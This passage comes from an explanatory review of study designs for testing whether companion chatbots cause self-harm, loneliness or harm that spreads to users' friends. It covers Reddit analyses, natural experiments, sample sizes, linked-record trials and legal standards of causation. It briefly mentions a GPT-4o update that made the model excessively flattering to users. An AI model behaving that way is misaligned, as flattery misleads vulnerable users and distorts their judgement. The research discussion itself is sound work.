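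They did the same for three comparison groups: people in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not AI. People in the last group had no starting date, so the researchers invented one for each person.

Yuan and colleagues used how much people had posted in the year before, which words they used and how often they wrote about distress to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user (the propensity score). The researchers sorted everyone into 100 bands by this score and kept the 70 bands with enough Replika users and comparison users. That left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The largest remaining difference between the groups was 0.23 standard deviations, just below the study's limit of 0.25. Many researchers prefer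 a limit of 0.1.

The main analysis was a difference-in-differences, which removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over time. The researchers counted posts about loneliness or suicidal thoughts using software trained on posts from forums about those subjects. The table shows the extra change among Replika users, in percentage points of their posts. All six results were statistically significant.

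| Comparison group | Suicidal thoughts | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot users | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| Voice assistant users | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| No AI forums | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Someone who writes 100 posts would therefore write about one more post that the software links to suicidal thoughts. The relative differences, which the paper calculates separately, sound much larger, at 28% to 52% for suicidal thoughts and 63% to 106% for loneliness.

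Most of the difference in loneliness comes from declines in the comparison groups. On the paper's scale, lonely language rose by only 0.03 among Replika users, while it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the other groups. Suicidal language rose by 0.12 among Replika users and fell by 0.10 to 0.19 among the others. Replika may have kept its users from recovering as other people did, but the matching could also produce this pattern. For example, a usually cheerful ChatGPT user who went through a divorce that year might be matched with a Replika user who is always lonely. The ChatGPT user would then recover while the Replika user stayed the same.

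The starting date is another weakness, because it marks someone's first post in a Replika forum rather than their first conversation with Replika. Someone may have used the app happily for a year and joined the forum only when something went wrong. The year after that date also includes posts in Replika forums, where people discuss companionship and loneliness, while the year before cannot include any. This change of subject could raise the scores even if the writer felt no different.

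A difference-in-differences analysis also assumes that both groups would have changed equally without Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked this with graphs of the year before, but the graphs were smoothed, which could easily hide a crisis in the last few weeks. They acknowledge that other events in people's lives may have affected the results and that the study can't establish causality.

The study used language on Reddit as a surrogate outcome and did not measure self-harm. The software was right about 90% of the time in tests, but suicidal posts are rare in ordinary conversation, so many of the posts it flags may be false alarms. People who write more about loneliness may be lonelier, or may just have become more willing to talk about it. The study is reasonable evidence that people who join Replika forums go on to write more about suicidal thoughts than similar people do, but weak evidence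 that Replika causes those thoughts.

### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, Replika removed a feature that let users role-play sexual relationships with their companions. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about minors, but the company removed the feature worldwide and without warning. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treated the removal as a natural experiment. They compared 3,072 posts in Replika forums from the weeks before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it.

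Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The baseline is so small that four more such posts in January would have halved the relative increase. The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so the mix of people posting had probably changed. Negative posts rose far more than they did around the same date in 2022 or around another Replika update, but those comparisons covered general mood, not mental health. De Freitas and colleagues concede that the posts alone cannot establish causation.

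This event makes the study by Yuan and colleagues harder to interpret. There were about a quarter as many posts in these two months as they searched over two years, although the two studies covered slightly different forums. Many of their Replika users may have joined a forum to complain about the change, so part of the effect attributed to Replika could be distress at losing one of its features.

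*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 such disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026 and analysed 19 of them with an interrupted time series. The data were 7.1 million posts and comments in forums about the affected products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. The odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5% when a disruption began, with an interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The factor by which the odds changed was about 1.46 times as large for disruptions that removed something users' relationships depended on, such as a feature or a whole companion, as for other disruptions.

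Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a documented backlash, except when users lost the companion completely. The average reaction they found is therefore probably stronger than the average for all such changes. The study's software and forums also have the same limits as those in the earlier Reddit study.

Distress after people lose access to a chatbot does not show that the chatbot was good for them, just as it does not in studies that pay people to pause their use. This problem affects every natural experiment in which people lose access. If a harmful companion chatbot disappears, self-harm might rise for two weeks and then fall below its old level, and a study that ended after those two weeks would measure only the rise.

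### Outages and bans

An outage affects everyone who would have used the chatbot during those hours, whatever state they are in. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) measured how long ChatGPT outages overlapped with the time students spent on each question, and used the overlap to estimate how relying on ChatGPT affected their grades. Researchers could study mood in the same way if many users reported it several times a day. They would compare reports made during an outage with reports from the same hours in other weeks.

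Existing work on outages and feelings is much less precise. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* describes frustration, humour and anxiety on Reddit during the ChatGPT outage of December 2024. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's 10 hour outage has given me a new perspective on AI*, readers describe how hard it was to cope during a ten-hour outage. Neither counted health outcomes.

Outages are too short to reveal effects on rare harms such as suicide. Even if all of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had lost access for ten hours, about 82 of them would have died by suicide during the outage at the worldwide rate, and that number would typically vary by about nine by chance. Many people would also have switched to another chatbot or waited. An outage can at best show the effect of missing a conversation that day, not the effect of months of earlier ones.

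Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 lasted about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with others in Austria and France, using data on over 8,000 people. Among developers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. After that there was no detectable effect. The use of VPNs and Tor, which can hide a user's location, had risen, so many people seem to have got round the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also examined searches for VPNs, comparing Italy with a prediction based on other countries.

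These studies did not measure mental health. One could compare self-harm in Italy and France before and during the ban, but any effect would be hard to detect because most Italians did not use ChatGPT then. Italy has roughly 330 suicides a month. If 5% of Italians had used ChatGPT, and losing access had lowered their risk by a fifth, there would have been about three fewer deaths a month, while the monthly number typically varies by about 18 by chance.

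### Age limits, withdrawn models and staggered releases

Character.AI's restriction on minors is more promising. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Some teenagers had reportedly used the site for up to seven hours a day (*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, 2026), so the change in their exposure was large. Researchers could compare the change in self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds with the change among 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept access.

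The age limit also lets researchers compare people just under 18 with people just over 18. Many other things change at that age, including the right to buy alcohol in some countries and the move to adult mental health services, but they also did before November 2025. If self-harm now rises more at 18 than it did before that date, access to the chatbot is a possible reason.

False ages could distort both comparisons. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI's earlier age limits as weakly enforced, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about the new checks. Any 17-year-olds who kept access by claiming to be 19 would make the two groups more alike, as would any who moved to another companion chatbot. The company also began limiting minors' hours before the cut-off, so the restriction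 has no single start date. Do and colleagues list it among their 30 disruptions, but forum posts rarely give a writer's age and cannot replace hospital records.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model to which some users were attached, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It brought the model back for paying users after protests, then withdrew it again in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes part of this sequence. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined the protest posts. According to The Decoder's summary, about 27% contained signs of attachment to the model, and about 13% mentioned relying on it for practical tasks. These are shares of protest posts, not of GPT-4o's users. De Freitas's group has also treated the GPT-5 launch as a natural experiment, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026).

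To learn whether GPT-4o had been harming people, a researcher would compare its regular users with ChatGPT users who had mostly chosen other models, and follow both groups for many months. It would be worse to compare paying users, who regained access to GPT-4o after it was withdrawn, with free users, who did not, because the people who missed the model most had a reason to pay. Either comparison would measure the difference between two models rather than the effect of having no chatbot.

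An earlier change to GPT-4o might be more useful. In April 2025, an update made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Users did not ask for the update, and nobody lost a companion because of it, so grief cannot explain any harm that occurred while it was in place. But the update reached ChatGPT users generally, so the only unaffected people were those who used something else, and few cases of a harm as rare as self-harm would occur in so short a time. OpenAI could at least check whether conversations about suicidal thoughts changed during those days.

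If a company releases a product in one country months before releasing it in another, the second country can be the comparison group until then. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which studies programmers, lists regional releases, price changes and eligibility limits as ways to get stronger evidence of cause and effect. The same approach would work for health if the release dates were unrelated to local trends in self-harm.

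The effects of a chatbot's release are hard to study, even when the date is known precisely, because people adopt chatbots slowly. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether people posted less on Reddit after ChatGPT came out, then repeated the analysis for 66 dates when nothing had happened. On one measure, all 66 false dates showed an apparent fall, so a fall at the real launch was not evidence of an effect. Any study that links a rise in self-harm to a chatbot's release needs a similar check.

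### How many people a study needs

Suppose that a researcher divides people into two equal groups, of which only one is exposed to a chatbot, and counts how many in each come to harm within a year. Let p₀ be the risk without the chatbot and p₁ the risk with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, which gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

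About 0.6% of American adults report a suicide attempt in a given year. If a chatbot raised that risk by a fifth, to 0.72%, the study would need

n = 7.85 × (0.005964 + 0.007148) / 0.0012² ≈ 71,000

people in each group. For suicide itself, at the American rate of about 14 per 100,000, it would need about 3.1 million. Larger effects are much easier to detect.

| Relative risk | Per group, yearly risk of 0.6% | Per group, 14 per 100,000 |
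|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 71,000 | 3.1 million |
| 1.5 | 13,000 | 560,000 |
| 2.0 | 3,900 | 170,000 |

To detect a relative risk of 1.2, the study needs about 950 cases of harm in total, however rare the harm is. The chatbot trials described so far had at most about 15,000 participants, and most had far fewer. Even if these trials had measured suicide attempts, they could not have detected a 20% rise.

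The figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the chatbot affects everyone in the exposed group. If it raises the risk by 20%, but only among the 10% of users who confide in it every night, the average risk rises by 2%, and the study of suicide attempts would need about 6.6 million people in each group. Recruiting only people who already use a chatbot heavily or for emotional support would be much more efficient.

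Only companies and national registers have records on this scale. Even Denmark's registers, which can link each resident's hospital visits and deaths, cover about six million people, slightly fewer than the 6.2 million needed for the study of suicide. Registers also don't record who uses a chatbot, and the companies that have this information don't know which users end up in hospital.

### Random versions and health records

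The strongest feasible study would combine the two kinds of record. Online companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. According to Do and colleagues, the companion app Chai has experimentally limited how much of their chat history users could see. A company could use the same system to compare its present model with a safer one, counting hospital visits for self-harm in each group.

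Before assigning anyone to a version, the company would ask users to take part and to let their health records be linked. If it asked afterwards, people might drop out for reasons connected with the version they had received. If 5% agreed, the company would have to invite nearly 3 million users to study suicide attempts, and about 124 million to study suicide. People who agree may be less troubled than those who refuse, which would limit how widely the result applies, but the groups assigned to the two versions would still be comparable.

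An independent organisation would then link the records. The company would send it each participant's identifying details and assigned version, but no conversations. The health register would send it the dates of hospital visits and deaths. The organisation would match the two lists, remove the names and give researchers a table showing only the version and the outcome. This would keep medical records from the company and chats from the health service. Researchers would have to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who stopped using the app after a week, since people may stop because it is harming them.

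Existing users could distort the comparison. Someone whose companion suddenly becomes more cautious may mourn the old one, and that distress would count against the safer version. De Freitas and colleagues tested a possible remedy by asking roughly 160 companion users to imagine that their companion had turned cold. Those who were told they could go back to the old version expected to mourn less, 39 points on a 100-point scale instead of 51. In a trial, however, people who went back would no longer be using the version they were assigned. It may be better to assign versions when people first open an account, so that nobody loses a companion they already know. But few new users will become heavy users, so the study would have to be larger.

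A trial of this kind would count serious harm directly rather than use a surrogate outcome, although participants might also use other companies' products.

### A person's high-use and low-use periods

Linked records would also let researchers compare each person with themselves. In a self-controlled case series, a method from drug safety, researchers study only people who experienced the harm and check whether it happened more often during periods of exposure. The method needs far fewer people than a trial and rules out lasting differences between people as the explanation.

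Suppose that 500 chatbot users each go to hospital once in a year because of self-harm, and that each has 30 days of heavy use and 335 days of light use. If use makes no difference, about 41 of the 500 visits should follow self-harm on a heavy day. If 80 do, the rate on heavy days is

(80/30) / (420/335) ≈ 2.1

times the rate on light days.

The weakness is reverse causation, since a crisis may lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night. Researchers can check for this by counting self-harm in the fortnight before each period of heavy use. If the rate was already high then, distress probably came first. They could also use changes in exposure that the person did not choose, such as an outage or a new limit on messages. The standard method assumes that the harm does not alter later exposure, so it suits non-fatal self-harm better than suicide. Even then, researchers would have to allow for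 time in hospital, when patients may have no phone.

A simple before-and-after study of users is less informative. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people functioned day to day over their first four weeks with Ash, a mental health support chatbot. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would improve over the next month anyway. Comparing several periods of high and low use for each person would reduce this problem.

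### Who holds the data and what gets published

For now, companies decide which of these studies are possible. Yuan and colleagues note that outside researchers often cannot reach a broader range of users without the companies' help. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, used software to analyse over 3 million conversations for emotional content in a way designed to protect users' privacy. It also surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. Outsiders could not have found those users among the many who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks. However, the study did not link anyone to health records.

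A company that controls the data can also mislead without publishing anything false, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a new version of a model raises the risk of a suicide attempt by a fifth, and the company runs ten separate tests with about 7,100 people in each group. Each test has only about a 14% chance of a statistically significant result, so eight or nine of the ten will probably show no significant difference. The company could publish those and withhold the others. If it combined all ten, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the harm.

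Selection can also exaggerate harm. A researcher who searches forums for a dozen kinds of distress may emphasise the ones that rose, and journal editors may reject a null result as uninteresting. Do and colleagues' rule of including mainly changes that caused a backlash has a similar effect, although they state the rule openly.

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem by publicly registering each trial's main outcome and planned analysis before the trial starts. Companies could do the same for any test that measures harm, and let an independent group hold the linked data and publish the result whatever it is. Published results should give the estimated effect and its confidence interval, so that others can pool the results of small tests. These measures would not cover tests that a company never registers, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those there are.

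## Evidence that harm passes beyond the user

Even if a company ran every trial described so far and published all the results, they would not show whether harm had reached its users' friends, because the company's records cover only people with accounts. To find out whether harm spreads, researchers have to measure it in people who never used the chatbot, or who encountered a bot only when it appeared to be another person.

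### Why harm to users is not enough

Suppose a trial proves that a chatbot led 100 users to start drinking heavily. If each new heavy drinker leads *r* other people to start, on average, and each of those leads *r* more, the total is

100 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 100 / (1 − r),

as long as *r* is below 1. The total is 111 if *r* is 0.1 and 200 if *r* is 0.5. The trial measures the first 100 and contains no information about *r*, which depends on how a behaviour passes between people. The roommate studies suggest that *r* is above zero for drinking among male students, but they found little sign of it for self-injury.

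Spillover can also happen without contagion. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* uses "spillover" for any effect of one person's exposure on another person's health, and "contagion" only where one person's outcome affects another's. A boy might repeat a chatbot's hopeless remarks to a friend who then harms herself, although he never harms himself. Or he might send her a screenshot, so she reads the chatbot's words without opening the app. A study would miss both cases if it followed users' friends only when the users had harmed themselves.

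Evidence about companions has even less bearing on social bots, which would have to influence people by passing as their peers.

### How spillover distorts ordinary comparisons

Spillover can shrink the difference between users and non-users, and a valid analysis has to allow for it, as Aronow, Eckles and colleagues explain in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020). Suppose nobody uses a certain chatbot in some schools, while in others researchers give it to a random half of the pupils and some of the harm spreads to their classmates. Comparing users only with those classmates would understate the harm.

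| Pupils | Number | Self-harm within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Schools without the chatbot | 2,000 | 40 (2.0%) |
| Users in schools with the chatbot | 1,000 | 35 (3.5%) |
| Non-users in the same schools | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) |

The schools with the chatbot had 60 cases instead of 40, so the chatbot caused 20. A trial run only in those schools would compare 35 cases among users with 25 among non-users and find only ten extra. It would miss the other ten because the non-users were partly exposed too. Surveys have the same problem, since many of the non-users in them have friends who use chatbots.

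Something similar happened in a 1980s trial of a cholera vaccine in Bangladesh, though there the spillover was beneficial. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) describes a reanalysis of the trial, which covered about 122,000 women and children. The difference in cholera risk between vaccinated and unvaccinated people tended to be smaller in neighbourhoods where more people had been vaccinated, and it was not significant where coverage was high. This was probably because vaccinated people also protected their unvaccinated neighbours, so comparing the two groups hid the vaccine's benefit. Similarly, if most of a school used a harmful chatbot and the harm spread to non-users, comparing users with non-users could make the chatbot look harmless.

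### Bots in groups of people

Nicholas Christakis, one of the two researchers behind the Framingham obesity study, later ran experiments in which bots joined groups of people. In Shirado and Christakis (2017), *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, 4,000 people played an online game in 230 networks of 20 players. Players chose one of three colours and could see only their neighbours' choices, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. In most games, three of the players were bots, and nobody told the human players.

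Groups did best when the bots had the three best-connected positions and chose a colour at random 10% of the time. Of 20 such groups, 17 solved the puzzle within five minutes, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. Groups get stuck when everybody makes the choice that looks best from their own position, and an occasional random choice can free them. Pairs of people with no link to a bot also benefited. When the bots chose at random 30% of the time, even players at the edge of the network became more erratic, which is the closest the experiment came to showing bad behaviour spread.

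Only one of the nine combinations of position and randomness clearly beat the groups without bots. With nine comparisons, the probability of at least one result that strong by luck alone is about one in eight. But an overall test of all the combinations found a significant difference, so luck is not the most likely explanation.

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, studied generosity. In each round, each of the 16 people in a group chose whether to pay five cents per neighbour to give every neighbour ten cents. Without bots, the share who paid fell from 65.1% to 36.4% over 30 rounds. Bots that only set an example by always paying made little difference. When bots also offered people the chance to cut ties with neighbours who had not paid, the share rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. When they instead offered new ties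 to people who had paid, the share fell from 69.9% to 31.7%, much as it did without bots. There were only eight groups for each strategy, and people in a group influence one another, so these percentages are less precise than they would be if the 1,024 participants had acted independently.

The successful bots worked by changing who was connected to whom. An AI companion that persuades its user to drop friends might therefore affect those friends too, even if they never imitate the user. But the players in both experiments risked losing only small sums of money and some time, and the results do not show that harmful behaviour would spread in the same way.

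A language model can also influence whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people in networks with a bot tended to follow other people whose views were close to the bot's. This makes observational research even harder, because homophily usually precedes an exposure, but here the exposure helped produce it. A researcher who mapped friendships only after a chatbot had become popular might mistake the resulting similarity for influence between friends.

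*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to showing ordinary spillover. Talking to an opinionated chatbot changed users' opinions and how they later communicated with other people. For harm to spill over, those people would also have to change their behaviour.

A field experiment on Reddit looked for such effects on other people and found almost none. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, used accounts that looked like either a person or a bot to give awards to posts and comments. Each award came with a message that praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the writer had won a lottery. Over the next 12 hours, none of the eight kinds of award made recipients write more than a control group, and lottery awards from a bot made them write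 less.

Oda and colleagues measured spillover by counting other users' votes and replies to whatever the recipients wrote next. Only moral praise from an apparent human had an effect, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They acknowledge that the experiment, with about 270 posts or comments in each group, may have been too small. An award is also a far weaker influence than a conversation. The team considered adding a public comment by GPT-4 but found it extremely difficult to get varied comments that could pass as human, though newer models could presumably produce them.

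No study seems to have measured whether chatbot users pass self-harm or drug use on to people who don't use chatbots. The experiments make some kind of spillover plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how often either behaviour spreads this way.

### Social bots and drugs

Research on social bots has covered harmful products, but it counts posts rather than measuring their effects on readers. The e-cigarette bots that Allem and colleagues studied seem to have behaved more like salespeople than like fellow vapers, which probably limited their influence if bots influence people mainly by posing as peers. The odds of a hashtag being #starterskit were 2.88 times as high for bots as for humans, while the odds of it being #vapecommunity were only 0.19 times as high. However, bots also used #vapefamily relatively more often than humans did.

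*Topics of Nicotine-Related Discussions on Twitter* examined more than 300,000 posts and again found that new products made up a larger share of bots' posts than of other accounts' posts. Bots also promoted ways to quit smoking that have very little supporting evidence, such as wearing magnets behind the ear.

To show that bot posts changed behaviour, one would need to know how many people saw them and what those people did differently as a result. A million posts that only other bots read would harm nobody. A rise in vaping after a rise in bot posts would not prove that the posts caused it, because sellers may advertise more when demand is already growing.

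A social network could test whether bots' posts about drugs lead people to use drugs. It could hide the posts from a random half of its users, much as Facebook hid stories about shared links, and later ask both halves about their drug use. This would not expose anyone to anything new. Friends who saw the posts might still influence users who didn't, which would shrink the difference between the halves. Hiding the posts from whole communities chosen at random would work better.

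### Assigning schools, then pupils

A two-stage trial can separate the effect on users from the effect on the people around them. Researchers first randomly assign each school a share of pupils who will get the chatbot, such as none or half, and then choose those pupils at random. Let Y(1, p) be the rate of harm among users in schools where a share *p* of pupils have the chatbot, and Y(0, p) the rate among non-users in the same schools. Then

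direct effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)

spillover = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)

total effect on users = Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0) = direct effect + spillover.

In the invented schools, the direct effect is 1 percentage point and the spillover is 0.5 points, so the total effect on users is 1.5 points. Someone considering a ban would also want the overall effect, which compares all pupils in the two kinds of school and is 3.0% minus 2.0%, or 1 point. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) adds that researchers can extend the design over time to see how spillover develops.

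For ethical reasons, researchers would have to assign a safer version of the chatbot, offering it to half of the existing users at some schools and to none at others. If the chatbot's harm spreads to non-users, they would then experience less harm at the schools where some users had switched.

Halloran knows of no vaccine trial that has randomised both stages, but researchers have done so with health education in Honduras. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes how they assigned villages to a dosage and then assigned households within them. In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) mapped the face-to-face networks of 24,702 people in 176 villages, where some households received 22 months of health education. Across 117 outcomes, they found that knowledge spread more readily than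 behaviour, and that things spread more when they were easier to adopt. The effects reached friends of friends, one step less than the clustering of obesity in Framingham, although the outcomes are too different to compare directly. If chatbots' effects spread similarly, users' friends would pick up ideas more often than they acted on them.

These trials need many more people than trials that assign individuals. Pupils at one school tend to be alike, so 200 pupils from the same school provide less information than 200 from different schools. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this likeness, from 0 if pupils at a school are no more alike than pupils from different schools to 1 if they are all the same. With *m* pupils per school, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

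1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With 200 pupils per school and an ICC of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99, so the trial needs about three times as many people.

The factor can easily be larger. *Intraclass correlation values for adolescent health outcomes in secondary schools* (Shackleton, Hale and colleagues, 2016) gives an ICC of 0.03 for depressive mood among British pupils aged 15 and 16, which makes the factor 7. The ICC for illicit drug use was 0.06, which would make it almost 13. That is probably too high, because the ICC for drug use was calculated on a log-odds scale, which tends to give larger values than this formula needs. The paper gives no ICC for self-harm. Rare outcomes usually have a low ICC, so 0.01 may be a fair guess, but the ICC would be higher if self-harm does spread within schools.

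To detect the rise from 2.0% to 2.5% among non-users in the invented example with 80% power, a trial would need about 13,800 non-users from each kind of school if their outcomes were all independent. If it followed 200 non-users per school and the ICC was 0.01, it would need about 41,000 from each kind, which means just over 200 schools of each kind. With an ICC of 0.03, it would need about 480 schools of each kind. Following more non-users at each school would hardly help, because at that ICC even a very large school provides no more information than about 33 independent non-users (1/0.03).

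The design also assumes that pupils influence only people at their own school. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* states this as the condition that people in different groups have no contact. That is doubtful for teenagers, who have friends at other schools and online. If pupils at schools without the chatbot have friends who use it, the trial will underestimate spillover.

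Following users' friends would probably be cheaper. Researchers could ask each user to name three friends, then randomly assign the users to the present chatbot or a safer one and compare what happens to their friends. Only three friends would share each user, so the factor would stay close to 1. Researchers would have to collect the names before assigning the versions, because a chatbot may change whom its user spends time with. The friends would also have to agree to take part. This trial would miss effects on people less closely connected to the user, but if the effects pass from person to person, they should be strongest among close friends.

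### Searching for clusters

Health authorities can also look for clusters, meaning unusually many cases close together in place and time. With a common method, the scan statistic, they move a window of varying size across the area and period studied and compare the number of cases inside it with the number expected. They repeat the search on many simulated data sets in which the cases fall at random. A cluster is significant only if few of the simulations contain one as extreme.

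The simulations are necessary because a search across many towns and months is likely to find apparent clusters that arose by chance. Suppose a town averages 1.5 cases of serious self-harm a month. The chance of six or more in a given month is about 1 in 220. But 100 such towns have 1,200 town-months in a year, so about five months with six or more cases would be expected by chance.

A real cluster still doesn't prove contagion, since one event may have affected everyone in it. The timing of self-harm within a group of friends is more informative. People's tendency to befriend others like themselves easily explains why two friends both harm themselves at some point in their teens, but not why they do so within days of each other, unless the same event upset them both.

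Chat records could help distinguish these explanations. If the people in a cluster had all talked to the same character and did not know one another, the chatbot might have affected each of them separately, which would fit the broadcast claim. If only the first person had used it and the others were friends of that person, spillover would be more likely. An unusual idea could serve as a marker, much as mutations help epidemiologists trace who infected whom. Investigators might find it first in a chatbot's reply, then in the user's messages to a friend, and finally in what the friend did. Chatbot companies do not normally hold messages between friends, so investigators would also need people's phones.

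Researchers would also need records from similar people who came to no harm. If half the teenagers in a town use the same app, there is a 1 in 16 chance that four unrelated cases will all be users.

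## What courts and regulators accept as proof

A court has to decide a case about a cluster of self-harm even when researchers have left the cause an open question. In a US civil case, plaintiffs have to show only that their claims are more likely true than false. Regulators can often act on less evidence, because many of their powers don't depend on proof that a product has harmed anyone.

### General and individual causation in court

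A plaintiff who blames a product for an illness usually has to prove both that the product can cause the illness (general causation) and that it caused the plaintiff's own illness (individual causation). Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court explained in *Social Media Cases* (2025) that the two call for different experts. Her ruling concerned 11 general causation experts whom young users wanted to call against social media companies. Individual causation is a matter for an expert who knows the plaintiff's exposure and other possible causes, and the jury makes the final decision.

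Before a jury hears an expert, the judge decides whether the testimony is admissible. In California, judges exclude speculation and clearly unreliable reasoning, but may not choose between competing scientific opinions. Kuhl compared two earlier cases. In *Garner*, a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at the father's workplace. The trial judge excluded the son's experts because no study had linked diesel exhaust to lymphoma. An appeal court reversed that decision, partly because the first victims of a new hazard should not lose merely because research is unfinished. In *Onglyza*, an expert claimed that a diabetes drug caused heart failure, based on one clinical trial whose researchers had warned that the result might be a false positive. The expert had also ignored observational studies that found no link, and the courts excluded the testimony.

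For experts on chatbots, the situation is more like *Garner*, because so few studies have measured self-harm. But an expert who picked one alarming survey and ignored the others would risk the same outcome as in *Onglyza*.

Federal courts have often been stricter. *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* (Bloomberg Tax) reports that in litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, a court excluded the general causation experts and did not let plaintiffs testify that the drug had caused their diabetes. The court later ruled for the manufacturer without a trial. Courts can also exclude expert evidence on individual causation. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the plaintiff in the first test case over the blood-pressure drug valsartan lost after the court excluded the only expert on what had caused his liver cancer. In *Engilis v. Monsanto*, the court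 excluded an oncologist's opinion that a weedkiller had caused a man's leukaemia because the oncologist had not reliably ruled out obesity as a cause, according to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris.

A similar requirement would be hard to meet in most chatbot cases, because people who harm themselves usually have several other possible reasons for doing so. But judges differ, and the federal judge handling the social media cases admitted much of the plaintiffs' expert testimony. Lawyers at Hollingsworth LLP criticise that decision as a misuse of the federal rules.

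### When the risk doubles

Some courts have used relative risk to decide whether an exposure probably harmed a particular person. If the relative risk is RR, then for every RR cases among exposed people, one would have occurred anyway and RR − 1 are extra. The share of extra cases is

(RR − 1) / RR.

Among exposed people, the share of cases attributable to the exposure is 17% at a relative risk of 1.2, 50% at 2 and 67% at 3. A relative risk above 2 therefore seems to make it more likely than not that the exposure caused any given case. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 1995 to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach two years later.

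California does not require evidence that an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease. In *Garner*, an expert estimated that exposure to exhaust like the father's would cause at most 3,875 extra cancers per million people. About 20,000 Americans per million (2%) develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma at some point. Even if every extra cancer were of that type, the exhaust would account for only 3,875 of 23,875 cases, or 16%. The appeal court still allowed the expert to testify that the exhaust was more likely than not a cause of the father's lymphoma.

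The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have shown that the formula gives only the lowest possible chance of causation, even when the study has no bias. For the invented group of 10,000 lonely young people, it gives 10%. The true figure is 29%, but the chatbot also protected some of them, which offset some of the cases it caused. The trial's totals, 42 cases with the chatbot and 38 without, would be the same if the chatbot had caused all 42 cases and protected 38 other people, so the totals alone can only place the chance between 10% and 100%.

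The formula also misses cases where an exposure makes harm happen sooner. Suppose 100 people would all harm themselves at some point in the next ten years, and a chatbot makes each of them do so a year earlier. A study that counted only how many had harmed themselves by the end of the ten years would find a relative risk of 1, even though the chatbot had affected all 100.

A relative risk above 2 can be misleading too. In an earlier example, self-selection alone gave a harmless chatbot a relative risk of 2.2. Even with accurate figures, a strict cutoff at 2 would produce odd results. If chatbots only add cases and never prevent them, a company whose product had a relative risk of 1.5 might have 300 cases among its users, cause 100 of them and pay nothing. At a relative risk of 2.5, it might have 500 cases, cause 300 and pay for all 500. Some legal scholars would instead have companies pay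 each victim in proportion to the probability of causation. A relative risk of 2 is a useful rough guide to the strength of unbiased evidence, but there is no good scientific reason to treat it as a threshold.

### Suicide and the chain of causation

US courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and a death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for his death.

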